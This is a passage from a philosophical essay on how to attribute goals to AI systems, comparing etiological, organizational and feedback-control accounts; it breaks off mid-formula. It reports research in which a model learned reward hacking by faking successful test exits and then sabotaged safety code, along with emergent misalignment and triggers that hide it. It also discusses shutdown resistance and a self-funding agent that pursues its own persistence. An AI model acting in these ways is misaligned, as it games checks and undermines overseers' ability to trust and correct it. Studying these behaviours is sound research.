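In the coin experiments, the reward is correct but consistent with more than one goal. Language models often have the additional problem that the reward itself is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification and describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no better at being right. On the etiological account, the model wasn't malfunctioning, because the feedback favoured convincing evaluators.

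*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses training history to determine what counts as success for a language model, and describes how developers use human feedback. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on people's judgements of answers. The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of people. This history therefore supports at least three descriptions of what the language model is for: helping people, pleasing them, or getting a high score from a network that imitates their judgements.

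A model that learns a shortcut can also learn more worrying behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. One cheat was to make the program exit early in a way that looked like success. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code for safety research, although the training rewarded neither. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

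When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. An etiological theorist can say that the two histories differ, since training rewarded one model for breaking the rules and the other for doing something permitted. That description is fair, and it fits the finding of Barzdukas and colleagues that rewarding one of a character's habits can make the others more common. But no one could have predicted from the history alone that a model rewarded for making tests pass would go on to commit sabotage, because that depended on what the model already associated with cheating.

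Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar without using reward, in *Emergent Misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained a model on examples of insecure code written for users who had not asked for it, and the model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a class did not do this. Common remedies can hide such misalignment "behind contextual triggers", according to the title of a 2026 follow-up by Jan Dubiński and colleagues.

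### From a history to a prediction

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the difficulty that an agent with one goal can behave exactly like an agent with another throughout training and differently afterwards. Even so, on Millikan's etiological account, the CoinRun agent's goal was the coin, and running past it was an error. But the history that supports this verdict is the same whether the agent runs past the coin or stops for it, so we cannot use that history to predict which the agent will do.

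Assumptions about what networks learn easily can help, but they don't transfer reliably. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape mattered more in similar mazes.

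Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. They gave each object a score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. These agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training required it. This is some evidence against the view that they had no goals at all.

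Brown and Young also predict the preferences from the training history. In their model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object is worth a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 2, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If training then switches to a red diamond, that object is already worth 1 because it is red, so red and diamond rise by 0.5 each. The final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for cross and 0.5 for diamond.

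This simple case reproduces three findings from real agents. The value of crosses persists although the second stage never rewarded them, red gains value because both stages rewarded it, and diamonds gain less than they would have alone. Offered a black cross and a black diamond, the agent should choose the cross about 62% of the time when it reaches either, even though it was most recently rewarded for reaching diamonds.

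To predict new behaviour from an agent's training history, Brown and Young also needed a table of how strongly each feature affects learning, because some features are easier to learn than others and training on one can change the value of another. They had to estimate this table from the behaviour of trained agents in new mazes. With it, a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, all the agents had the same design and training method, and the experimenters knew in advance that the relevant features were four colours and six shapes, while nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

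## The organizational account: goals from self-maintenance

A training history can be consistent with several goals, as the CoinRun agent's was. The organizational account avoids this problem because it defines goals by what a system is doing now, not by how it came about. On this account, a system has a goal of its own if its activity helps keep it in existence, and the goal is to go on existing. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1790 that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. Like García-Valdecasas and Deacon, they think that selection requires organisms that already act purposefully, so it cannot be the source of their purposeful activity.

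### From constraints to a goal

The argument starts from the difference between a process, in which things change or run out, and a constraint, which channels a process but comes through it unchanged. A pipe, for example, directs water without turning into water. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give an exact definition. C is a constraint on the process that turns A into B, over a time scale τ, if and only if:

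1. Over the time τ, the process has a different outcome with C than without it.
2. Over the time τ, the features of C that make this difference stay the same.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They deliver oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and they keep their shape as the blood circulates. An enzyme also meets both. This type of protein speeds up a chemical reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and it is unchanged after it binds and releases the reacting molecules.

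Over longer periods, enzymes fall apart and blood vessels change, so something has to renew them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, assemble an enzyme by following the sequence of a messenger RNA strand. The ribosome and the RNA both affect the result and survive the process, so the enzyme depends on both. A set of constraints has closure when every member depends on others in the set and helps, directly or indirectly, to maintain them.

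A very simple cell might have a membrane and one kind of enzyme. Over a minute or so, the membrane keeps the cell's molecules close together, and the enzyme turns some of them into lipids, the fatty molecules that make up membranes. Neither changes much in that time, so both are constraints. Over many hours, both wear out. The membrane depends on the enzyme to make lipids that replace the ones it has lost. The enzyme also depends on the membrane, because the cell can build new enzymes only if the ingredients stay concentrated, and without the membrane they would drift away.

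A real cell does this with thousands of parts. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how metabolism makes proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble only in a fluid of the right composition, and how the cell maintains that fluid by controlling what crosses its membrane.

Suppose a poison blocks the lipid-making enzyme, and a tenth of the remaining membrane breaks down every hour. After ten hours, about 35% of the membrane is left. The cell's contents may have leaked out long before then, and the cell could not recover even if the poison wore off. Mossio and Bich point out that a computer's components, by contrast, do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart.

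Because of closure, the cell's activity produces some of the conditions the cell needs to exist. Mossio and Bich call this self-determination. What the cell does is therefore part of why it still exists. This explanation has the same form as Wright's formula, that X is there because it does Z, but it covers one cell's lifetime rather than a line of ancestors. Causes still come before their effects, since today's membrane holds together the reactions that repair tomorrow's. Mossio and Bich conclude that the cell's activity has a goal, which is the cell's own continued existence.

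This goal also sets a standard, since the cell must do certain things or cease to exist. Each constraint's function is what it contributes to maintaining the whole. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from its first beat. A knife, by contrast, is for cutting rather than for maintaining itself, and this purpose comes from the people who make and use it. Mossio and Bich call such purposes extrinsic and those of organisms intrinsic.

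Closure requires more than a circle of causes. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds. But the cycle does not produce the things that channel the water, such as the slope of the ground. A river does cut into its own bed, but the cycle would continue if it didn't. Mossio and Bich therefore deny that the water cycle has a goal.

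### Regulation and mistakes

A candle flame is harder to exclude. It keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax that fuels it, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen. Theorists disagree about whether a flame constrains itself or merely follows from the conditions around it. Mossio and Bich left the question open, but accepted that a flame has a very simple kind of goal if it does constrain itself.

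Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, finds this unsatisfactory and also identifies the opposite problem, that closure leaves out most of what organisms do. A cell that only had closure would make the same things all the time. Real cells have to keep changing what they do to stay alive. They break down glucose when they are low on energy, divide only at certain moments, and make only some of the proteins they could make.

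Bich therefore adds regulatory control, which requires constraints that act on other constraints and respond to conditions inside or outside the cell. Kinases, for example, are enzymes that can switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. Suppose the simple cell gains a protein that speeds up lipid production when the membrane gets thin. The cell can now respond to damage, whereas before it survived only where its fixed rate of production happened to be right. Bich describes this as the difference between having a goal and actively pursuing it.

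Regulation alone does not give a system a goal. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1953 that a feedback device can serve a purpose without having one, and Bich agrees. A thermostat serves the people who want a warm room, but its activity does nothing to produce or maintain the thermostat itself. On this point Bich disagrees with González de Prado and Saborido, who treat regulation itself as a source of purposes.

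The revision also allows for mistakes. In the original version, a system either maintained itself or died, so it could hardly do anything wrong short of dying. A regulated cell can do the wrong thing and then correct it. If a bacterium swims towards a useless chemical, we can call this a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, because the swim uses energy and does nothing to keep it alive.

Bich argues that a flame fails the new test because it has at most one constraint, no division of labour among parts, and no part that could adjust the others.

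### Molecules in a flask

García-Valdecasas (2021) objects in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that theories of this family still attribute goals to too many systems. In a simple autocatalytic set, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up that of C, and C speeds up that of A. If the molecules also break down over time, each depends on another in the way Montévil and Mossio define, yet it seems absurd to say that three kinds of molecule in a flask have a goal. The set also undermines the conditions it needs to continue, and its reactions make new molecules of A rather than preserving the old ones.

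In 2014 Mossio and Bich knew of no clear chemical example of closure outside living things, apart from theoretical and computer models. They thought a real one would have to be so complex that it would be on the edge of life, and they were willing to accept that it would have a goal. Bich's revision offers a better reply, because nothing regulates the three molecules, which react whenever their ingredients are available. But adding a fourth molecule that slows down A when B is plentiful would give the set a simple regulator. Bich would then have to either accept that four kinds of molecule can pursue a goal or explain how much regulation is enough.

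Garson raised a similar objection, that closure fits many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson is wrong to treat closure as a definition. Rider sees it as a very general model that leaves out detail on purpose, and thinks biologists should judge it by how well it guides their experiments. This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the theory as a test for goals. If a flask of molecules can fit the model without having a goal, fitting it does not establish that anything else has one. We also cannot conclude that an AI system lacks a goal merely because a model designed for cells describes it badly.

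García-Valdecasas also objects that the account does not identify who benefits. On this view, a purpose must be for the good of someone or something, as swimming towards sugar is good for a bacterium. Closure means that the parts maintain one another, but it does not establish for whose sake they do so, or even that they form a single individual. García-Valdecasas thinks that an individual needs a further constraint that unifies the network and resists its breakdown. The proposed alternative is teleodynamics, a theory in which several self-organizing processes are linked so that each stops the others from destroying the conditions they all need.

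The whole organism seems the natural beneficiary, since it is what continues to exist. Bich's regulators also come close to the unifying constraint that García-Valdecasas asks for, because they coordinate the parts in ways that maintain the whole. But neither point shows that continuing to exist is good for the organism. Knowing what a system's activity tends towards may be enough to predict what it will do, but we would also need to know whether anything is good or bad for it before we could decide whether switching it off would wrong it.

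### From staying alive to acting

A cell in a potato maintains itself, but we might hesitate to call it an agent. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined agency by three conditions, summarised in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025). The system must be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. It must also be the source of its own actions, which creates an asymmetry between it and its surroundings. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Finally, the system must have norms or goals and regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to them.

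Closure helps with two of these conditions. It marks out an individual as the set of parts that maintain one another, and it supplies a norm, since some ways of behaving keep the individual going and others destroy it. *E. coli* meets the remaining condition because it powers and steers its own swimming. The maze network chooses the mouse's moves, but its programmers decided what to include in the network and also chose the reward, which is its only obvious norm.

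Some of what an animal does may not serve its survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the account from bodies to behaviour, which they think can also maintain itself. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that cuts it deeper. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that support it, which makes the animal more likely to repeat it.

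Barandiaran and Rama think an agent needs a web of habits that support one another. A single habit is not enough in their view, and they liken it to a parasite. Suppose someone cycles to work, goes to bed early enough to do so, and spends the saved bus fare on bicycle repairs. If one of these habits lapses, the others become harder to keep up. The web then has its own conditions for continuing, which can differ from the body's. A smoker's habits, for example, may sustain one another for decades while damaging the smoker's lungs.

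On their view, a goal is a temporary constraint on other patterns of behaviour. To show that behaviour has a goal, they require evidence that the system starts the action in relation to the goal, adjusts it when something interferes, and ends it in a way that makes sense, whether by registering success, persisting or giving up. It is doubtful that the CoinRun agents that ran through the permeable wall meet the last requirement, since nothing in their behaviour marked success or failure.

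Barandiaran and Rama also explain error differently from Millikan. They define it as a failure of coordination among a system's own habits and goals, rather than a departure from what selection favoured. On their account, an agent that ignores the coin makes an error only if doing so interferes with something else it is doing.

### Weights, chips and electricity bills

The definitions apply quite easily to a language model. Its weights are a constraint while it answers a question, because different weights would give a different answer and answering leaves the weights unchanged. The chips are constraints too, since they direct electric currents and last for years.

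But the weights and chips do not depend on the computation, so the model has constraints without closure. A storage device holds the weights, technicians replace the device when it fails, and a factory made the chips. If nobody asks the model anything for ten hours, its weights do not change, whereas the poisoned cell loses most of its membrane in that time.

Even an ordinary computer can contain a small loop. Many laptops run a program that turns on a fan when the processor gets hot. The program runs on that same processor, so by protecting it, the program helps keep itself running. A defender of the account can reply that cooling only slows wear and does not produce or repair anything. That seems right, but Mossio and Bich require an organism to maintain only some of its constraints, so they still need to say how much a system must do for itself.

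Training ordinarily doesn't close the loop, even though a network's outputs help determine how its weights change. The weights are what the training process produces. Its constraints are the training program, the data and the chips, and the network ordinarily produces none of them. The weights also don't need further training to last. A network in training is therefore more like the river that cuts its own bed, which changes the river's course but doesn't keep the river in existence.

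Habits, as Barandiaran and Rama describe them, are a closer match, because ordinary gradient training favours actions that are already common. But a person's habits fade without practice, while a network keeps its habits after training stops, whether it uses them or not. If a network never stopped learning, and new training overwrote the skills it no longer used, it might develop behaviours that lasted only because each gave it occasion to practise the others. The norm of such a system would be to preserve its ways of behaving, which might have little to do with keeping a particular machine switched on.

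A model also helps to pay for its own upkeep, because customers pay for its answers and the developer spends some of the revenue on electricity and new chips. But if anything here has closure, it is the whole company, including its staff. Mossio and Bich allow that systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems, might have closure with living things among their parts. The model would then be part of the company, as a heart is part of a body. It might have the function of earning revenue, but the goal of continuing to exist would belong to the company, which can replace the model with a more profitable one.

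The hardest case is an agent that pays for its own computing. Suppose it earns money by translating documents and rents a server for $10 a day from a provider that deletes its files if the account is empty. If it has $70 and stops translating, it will be gone in a week. Like the cell, it exists only as long as it stays active.

On a strict reading of the account, the agent still lacks closure because it buys everything it needs and makes none of its own parts. A hermit crab lives in a shell that a snail grew, but it produces its own muscles and enzymes. On a looser reading, buying is a form of maintenance. The agent's payment routine affects whether the server stays available, and making a payment does not change the routine, so the routine could count as a constraint on the server's upkeep. If the agent also takes on more work when its balance falls, it has something like Bich's regulatory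 control.

The looser reading is hard to rule out for anyone who thinks that only a system's present organization matters. On that view, it doesn't matter that a programmer set up the arrangement, or that the threat to the agent comes from a contract rather than chemical decay. But if the developer tops up the account whenever the agent runs at a loss, the agent's work isn't what keeps it in existence. And if other copies use the same weights, deleting this agent removes only its memory files and its account, so any goal of continued existence would be a goal of preserving those.

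### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger uses the organizational account to argue that today's AI systems are not agents and that no purely algorithmic system will be. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and this goal comes from the way the organism continually makes itself, not from anyone else. An algorithm gets its instructions, objectives, data and computing environment from people. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on someone else's behalf, even if it has some freedom to choose among tasks.

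Two further differences are meant to support this conclusion. Engineers design computers with software and hardware as separate as possible, whereas in an organism the two are inseparable. An organism also lives in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and the problem itself is often unclear, while an algorithm operates in a small world, where everything is already well defined.

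The argument from outside origins is weak. Organisms also get their genes and their first cell from elsewhere, and a goal's origin can't disqualify it under an account that disregards history. Designers also don't determine everything a trained network pursues, since nobody told the CoinRun agents to run past the coin. The better argument is that current systems do little or nothing to maintain themselves. But that depends on how people build and run them, and the self-funding agent shows how it might change, so it does not support the claim that no algorithm could ever be an agent.

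Jaeger also infers that systems without agency will not achieve general intelligence. That doesn't follow from a lack of closure alone, because a system can be good at a task whether or not it has goals of its own. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis 2017) gives a small example of how a system's success at a task may not reflect its internal organization.

Albantakis describes an experiment with simulated creatures in a world 16 units wide and 36 high. Blocks fell one at a time, and the creatures had to catch small ones and avoid large ones. Each creature had a network of at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. The researchers evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them reached a perfect score. Six of those 13 had networks with feedback loops. In the other seven, signals travelled only from the sensors to the motors.

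A forward-only network and one with loops could be equally successful, but they differed in causal integration. Albantakis measures this with Φ (phi), roughly the information about a system's own causes and effects that is lost however we divide it in two. Φ is zero for a forward-only network, because some part of it is always unaffected by the rest. In one of the networks with a loop, two inner elements constrained each other, and Φ for that pair was above zero. Albantakis argues that only such a network contains an entity distinct from its surroundings, and so a goal could mean something to the system itself only in that kind of network.

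The experiment shows that we can infer little about a system's internal organization from perfect performance. It is weaker evidence about goals, because it bears on them only if goals require integration. Integration is also different from closure. The two elements affect each other's states, but neither keeps the other in existence. In a harder version of the task that required more memory, evolution tended to produce more integrated networks. So integration may help in practice, even though a large enough forward-only network could in principle perform the same task.

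### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, the set of choices we make before applying each condition for agency. One choice is where to draw the agent's boundary. We can treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the earlier ones as part of its environment. Another is which variables to include in our description of causes. Whether the agent is the source of its actions depends on that choice.

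Whether a system has a goal also depends on how we describe it. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. We need some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless. Whether a system is adaptive depends on the description too. A fixed policy is adaptive if we mean that it responds differently to different situations, but not if we mean that its response to the same situation can change.

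If this is right, Jaeger's verdict on artificial agents is incomplete until we know which frame he assumes. An organizational theorist can reply that closure gives us a principled way to choose the frame. Montévil and Mossio propose using closure to draw the boundaries between interacting systems. Our choice of variables affects which dependencies we notice, but it doesn't change the dependencies themselves. A cell that loses its membrane will die even if our description leaves the membrane out.

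This reply works well for a cell, because so many dependencies coincide at the same boundary, but less well for the self-funding agent. If we draw the boundary around the program, the system makes none of its own parts. If we include the cloud provider, the system repairs its own servers, but it also contains technicians who have goals of their own. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they also suggest we might choose the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour.

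López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to replace the yes-or-no question with several that experiments could answer. Their general theory of agency starts from a diagram of a cell that makes and assembles its own parts. They delete relations from the diagram to see which abilities remain, and distinguish four conditions:

- **Autonomy:** the system renews the constraints that make it up.
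- **Goal-directedness:** its activity tends to keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it anticipates what may happen and adjusts its dealings with the environment accordingly.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change the variables and norms that define what it means for it to remain viable.

Some of these forms of organization cannot be ranked against each other. Constraints act, decay and recover at different speeds, so a claim that something maintains itself needs to include a time period. An experimenter could test such a claim, for example, by damaging one part and seeing whether the others restore it before they fail themselves.

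On this theory, persistence alone doesn't give a system goals, since a flame, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable for different reasons. A program that plans its moves has a form of anticipation, but its planning doesn't serve its own viability unless it also maintains itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't go as far as Jaeger, however. They hold that an internal purpose is one sign among several and cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

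### Survival as a goal of one's own

Even in biology, closure does not reliably predict behaviour. A Pacific salmon maintains itself for years, then swims upriver, spawns and dies, which we would not have predicted from its closure. Jaeger explains most such sacrifices by the benefit to offspring or other relatives, but that explanation appeals to evolution, not to the individual's self-maintenance.

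The account implies that a system without closure does not have survival as a goal of its own. An ordinary language model that is switched off has not failed by any standard that comes from its own organization. It might still resist being switched off, because if it has some other goal, from training or from a user's instructions, it may have a derived reason to keep running until it has achieved that goal, with or without closure.

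## The feedback-control account: goals from the correction of error

A thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence, so on the organizational account it has no goal of its own. On the feedback-control account it has one because it detects when the room is too cold and corrects this. Its history and upkeep don't matter on this account, which makes it the easiest of the three to apply to machines. The account also came out of work on a machine. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

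### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by a thing's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They admit that this definition is vague, but deny that it makes every machine purposeful. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement has no final condition, whereas the movement of a target-seeking torpedo does.

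The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which behaviour is controlled by the error, the difference between the system's present state and its final one. In positive feedback, some of a system's output is fed back and adds to its input, as in certain amplifiers. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that all purposeful behaviour needs "signals from the goal" at some time. They reserve "teleological" for behaviour that such signals keep correcting while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it is over before the snake's eyes could correct it.

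A controller that corrects its errors can still miss its goal. Suppose it starts with an error of 10 and removes half of the remaining error at each step. The error falls to 5, then 2.5, and continues towards zero. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, 10 becomes −15, then 22.5, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its target through such growing swings. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

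### Plasticity and goal persistence

In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a definition of goal-directed behaviour that would cover people, simpler organisms and machines. The definition required a system to adapt its behaviour to its target, and whether a system does so depends on what it would do in other circumstances. For example, a homing torpedo turns left when the ship is to its left, and would have turned right if the ship had been to its right.

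Ernest Nagel developed this into the best-known version of the account. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, summarises the two properties on which it rests:

- **Plasticity:** the system achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Goal persistence:** when something disturbs the system, within a certain range, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome.

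Nagel's standard example was the water content of our blood, which stays at about 90%. After a long drink, the kidneys remove water faster. After heavy sweating, the muscles release more water into the blood. The whole system can keep returning to 90% without any single organ representing that number.

Nagel also derived functions from goals. The function of shivering, for example, is what it contributes to the goal of keeping the body at 37°C. On this view, a network's cheese detector would have a function only if it contributed to a goal of the network or of some larger system.

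Since history does not matter on this account, Swampman has goals from the first moment. A designer's intentions do not settle what a machine's goal is either. As Tugby recounts, Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that someone could design a weapon that, against their intentions, was organized to kill innocent people. The developers of the CoinRun agents rewarded them only for reaching the coin, but the agents dodged obstacles and went back to heading right, so on this account heading right was their goal.

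That verdict depends on a change to the definition of purposeful behaviour since 1943. Agents that ran through the permeable wall kept going, so their behaviour had no obvious final condition and was not purposeful under the original definition. Later versions allow the target to be a path or direction, which is necessary if a beetle can have the goal of getting away from something.

### The marble in the bowl

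A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if we push it away. It has plasticity and goal persistence, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth. Nagel saw that if such cases counted, nearly every process that returns to equilibrium would be goal-directed, and the term would be useless.

Nagel therefore added a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds "somewhat obscure". The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. It is hard to say which variables the condition covers. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries five readings and rejects them all.

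| What the condition requires | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because both gravity and temperature affect its swing. |
| At least two independent forces restore the system. | A steel pendulum with a magnet under it passes. |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated. | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood. |
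| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring ones. | Most genuine cases fail, because a working system matches each disturbance with an equal correction. |
| They are independent except where the system itself balances them. | The marble passes, because the balance depends on the bowl. |

The last reading was Nagel's reply to a critic, which he illustrated with the governor on a steam engine, a pair of arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. No law of nature connects the two, so the machine's structure makes the correction happen. But Bedau points out that the same is true of the marble, which no longer rolls back if we smash the bowl.

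Bedau argues that the account fails because it defines goals without reference to value. Including value in the definition might exclude the marble, but we would then have to decide what is good for a machine before we could say whether it has a goal.

Ideas from the 1940s exclude the marble with fewer drawbacks. The 1943 classification counts the marble's behaviour as passive, since all its energy comes from whoever pushed it. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early summary of this work, adds that what mattered was a closed path around which signals carry information, and that energy was "immaterial". The governor has such a path, and disconnecting it removes only the correction and leaves the engine running. Similarly, a torpedo with a broken microphone keeps moving. In the bowl, the only thing that registers the marble's position is the force that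 moves it, so we can't remove the signal and leave the movement. The same is true of the magnetic pendulum. This test probably has borderline cases too, but it separates the marble from the thermostat.

Others would exclude the marble by holding that a system has a goal only if someone takes an interest in where it ends up. Bedau replies that undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

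Alignment researchers draw the same boundary. *The Road to Wanting*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes "wantlike" behaviour to thermostats and amoebas but not to a rock rolling downhill.

### The search for the Holy Grail

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the opposite problem, that the account leaves out some obvious goals. A knight can spend years searching for the Holy Grail, but if there is no Grail, it cannot send signals to correct the search. A software agent told to find a file that doesn't exist is in the same position.

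One reply is that the thermostat does not receive signals from its goal either. It receives a signal from the room, which is at 17 degrees, and compares it with a setting of 20. The knight can likewise compare each cup with an idea of the Grail, and the agent can compare each file name with the one it was given. The knight and the agent cannot tell whether they are getting closer, but they can register that they have not succeeded and look somewhere new. This fits the 1943 definition of error, though not the phrase "signals from the goal". It requires something inside the system to serve as the standard. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally represent their goals, but a dial setting may be enough.

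Another reply appeals to what the system would do if things were different. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. On this reply, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse because it would chase one if one appeared. But the cat would also go after a bowl of cream, and cream is not why it is crouching there. Tugby adds a case in which the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although catching one had been its goal. We could exclude such interference by saying that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing stopped it. But then we need a list of everything that might stop it, which could be endless. Without that list, the claim is empty, because anything that kept the cat from catching the mouse would count as interference.

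Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that makes such statements true, rather than using the statements to define goals. A cat can be after a mouse without ever catching one, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This view may be right, but it does not help us discover which goal a particular system has. Tugby is also unsure whether it can account for goals that are impossible to achieve.

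The cat's case matters more than the knight's for testing AI systems. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents were not heading for it, but such a test can distinguish only between the goals it was designed to separate. In the colour and shape experiments, agents consistently preferred some objects to others even though training had never made them choose between those objects, much like the cat's taste for cream.

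### Direction from a surrounding field

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock also start from plasticity and goal persistence, but they look outside the system for the source of its direction. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023), they argue that a goal-directed thing always moves within a larger field that guides it. One of their examples is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball of dung straight away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it. Some of these beetles steer by the Milky Way. Beetles lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky.

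The beetle needs its brain and legs, but they contain no information about which way to go. If it had inherited a fixed sequence of steps, one knock could have sent it in the wrong direction permanently. Because the sky is overhead wherever the beetle goes, the beetle can correct its course after any knock and start from anywhere.

In this theory, a field is anything physical that surrounds the guided thing and affects it consistently. The Earth's magnetic field, for example, guides sea turtles to the beach where they hatched. Babcock and McShea also count the whole population of Arctic mosquitoes as a field. The mosquitoes are so numerous that they can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herd moves towards places with fewer of them.

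*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) applies the theory to machines. A homing torpedo moves within the sound coming from a ship, and signals from phone masts guide a self-driving car. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, whereas a modern watch corrects itself using a signal from its owner's phone.

This theory is broad enough to count even a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, because gravity guides it, but only minimally. A beetle is much more goal-directed under the theory because it contains many nested levels of fields and guided parts, and many such systems side by side. This answers Nagel's complaint only if the degree of goal-directedness is useful to know, and it is not obvious that we can predict what a system will do by counting its nested levels.

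On this view, agency requires more than a goal. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one dragged out by a current and the other getting away from some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer is acting as an agent, because the fields that mainly direct the movement are inside that swimmer's brain. By the same standard, a falling rock has little agency, and a bacterium has some because it controls its own flagella.

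The fields in the swimmer's brain are wants. McShea and Babcock suppose that these are large patterns of neural activity surrounding the smaller centres that control movement. This could explain how a knight can search for a Grail that doesn't exist, since the desire exists and keeps returning the knight to the search. But they call the idea speculative and say it lacks positive evidence.

It is unclear whether a computer could have wants of this kind. McShea argued in *Machine wanting* (2013) that no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that only does logic will never have one. But McShea also allowed that a field might only virtually contain the thing it guides, so that an ordinary computer could simulate behaviour driven by wants. McShea suspected that physical containment works better and might need new hardware.

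The maze network has at least a virtual field, since it receives a picture of the maze at every step, wherever the mouse is. But the field does not explain the most important thing, which is why one agent heads for the coin and another for the far wall. When the coin and the wall are both on the screen, the two agents receive the same picture, and the difference between them lies in their weights. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that knowing the field is not enough to predict whether something will be goal-directed in it. Their theory is more useful as advice for experimenters, who can look for the outside information that an agent's corrections depend on and then hide it, as the researchers did with the beetles.

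### Measuring the two properties

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn goal persistence and plasticity into numbers. Their formula for goal persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

N is the number of moves the system makes, and G is the number of those that bring it closer to the goal. R is the probability that a system moving at random in the same place would make such a move. P is 1 if every move brings the system closer to the goal and 0 if the system does no better than chance.

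Suppose an agent makes 100 moves in an open space where half of the possible moves lead towards the goal, and 80 of its moves do. Then R is 0.5 and P = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If walls block most of the moves that don't lead towards the goal, so that R is 0.75, the same 80 out of 100 gives a P of only 0.2.

Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

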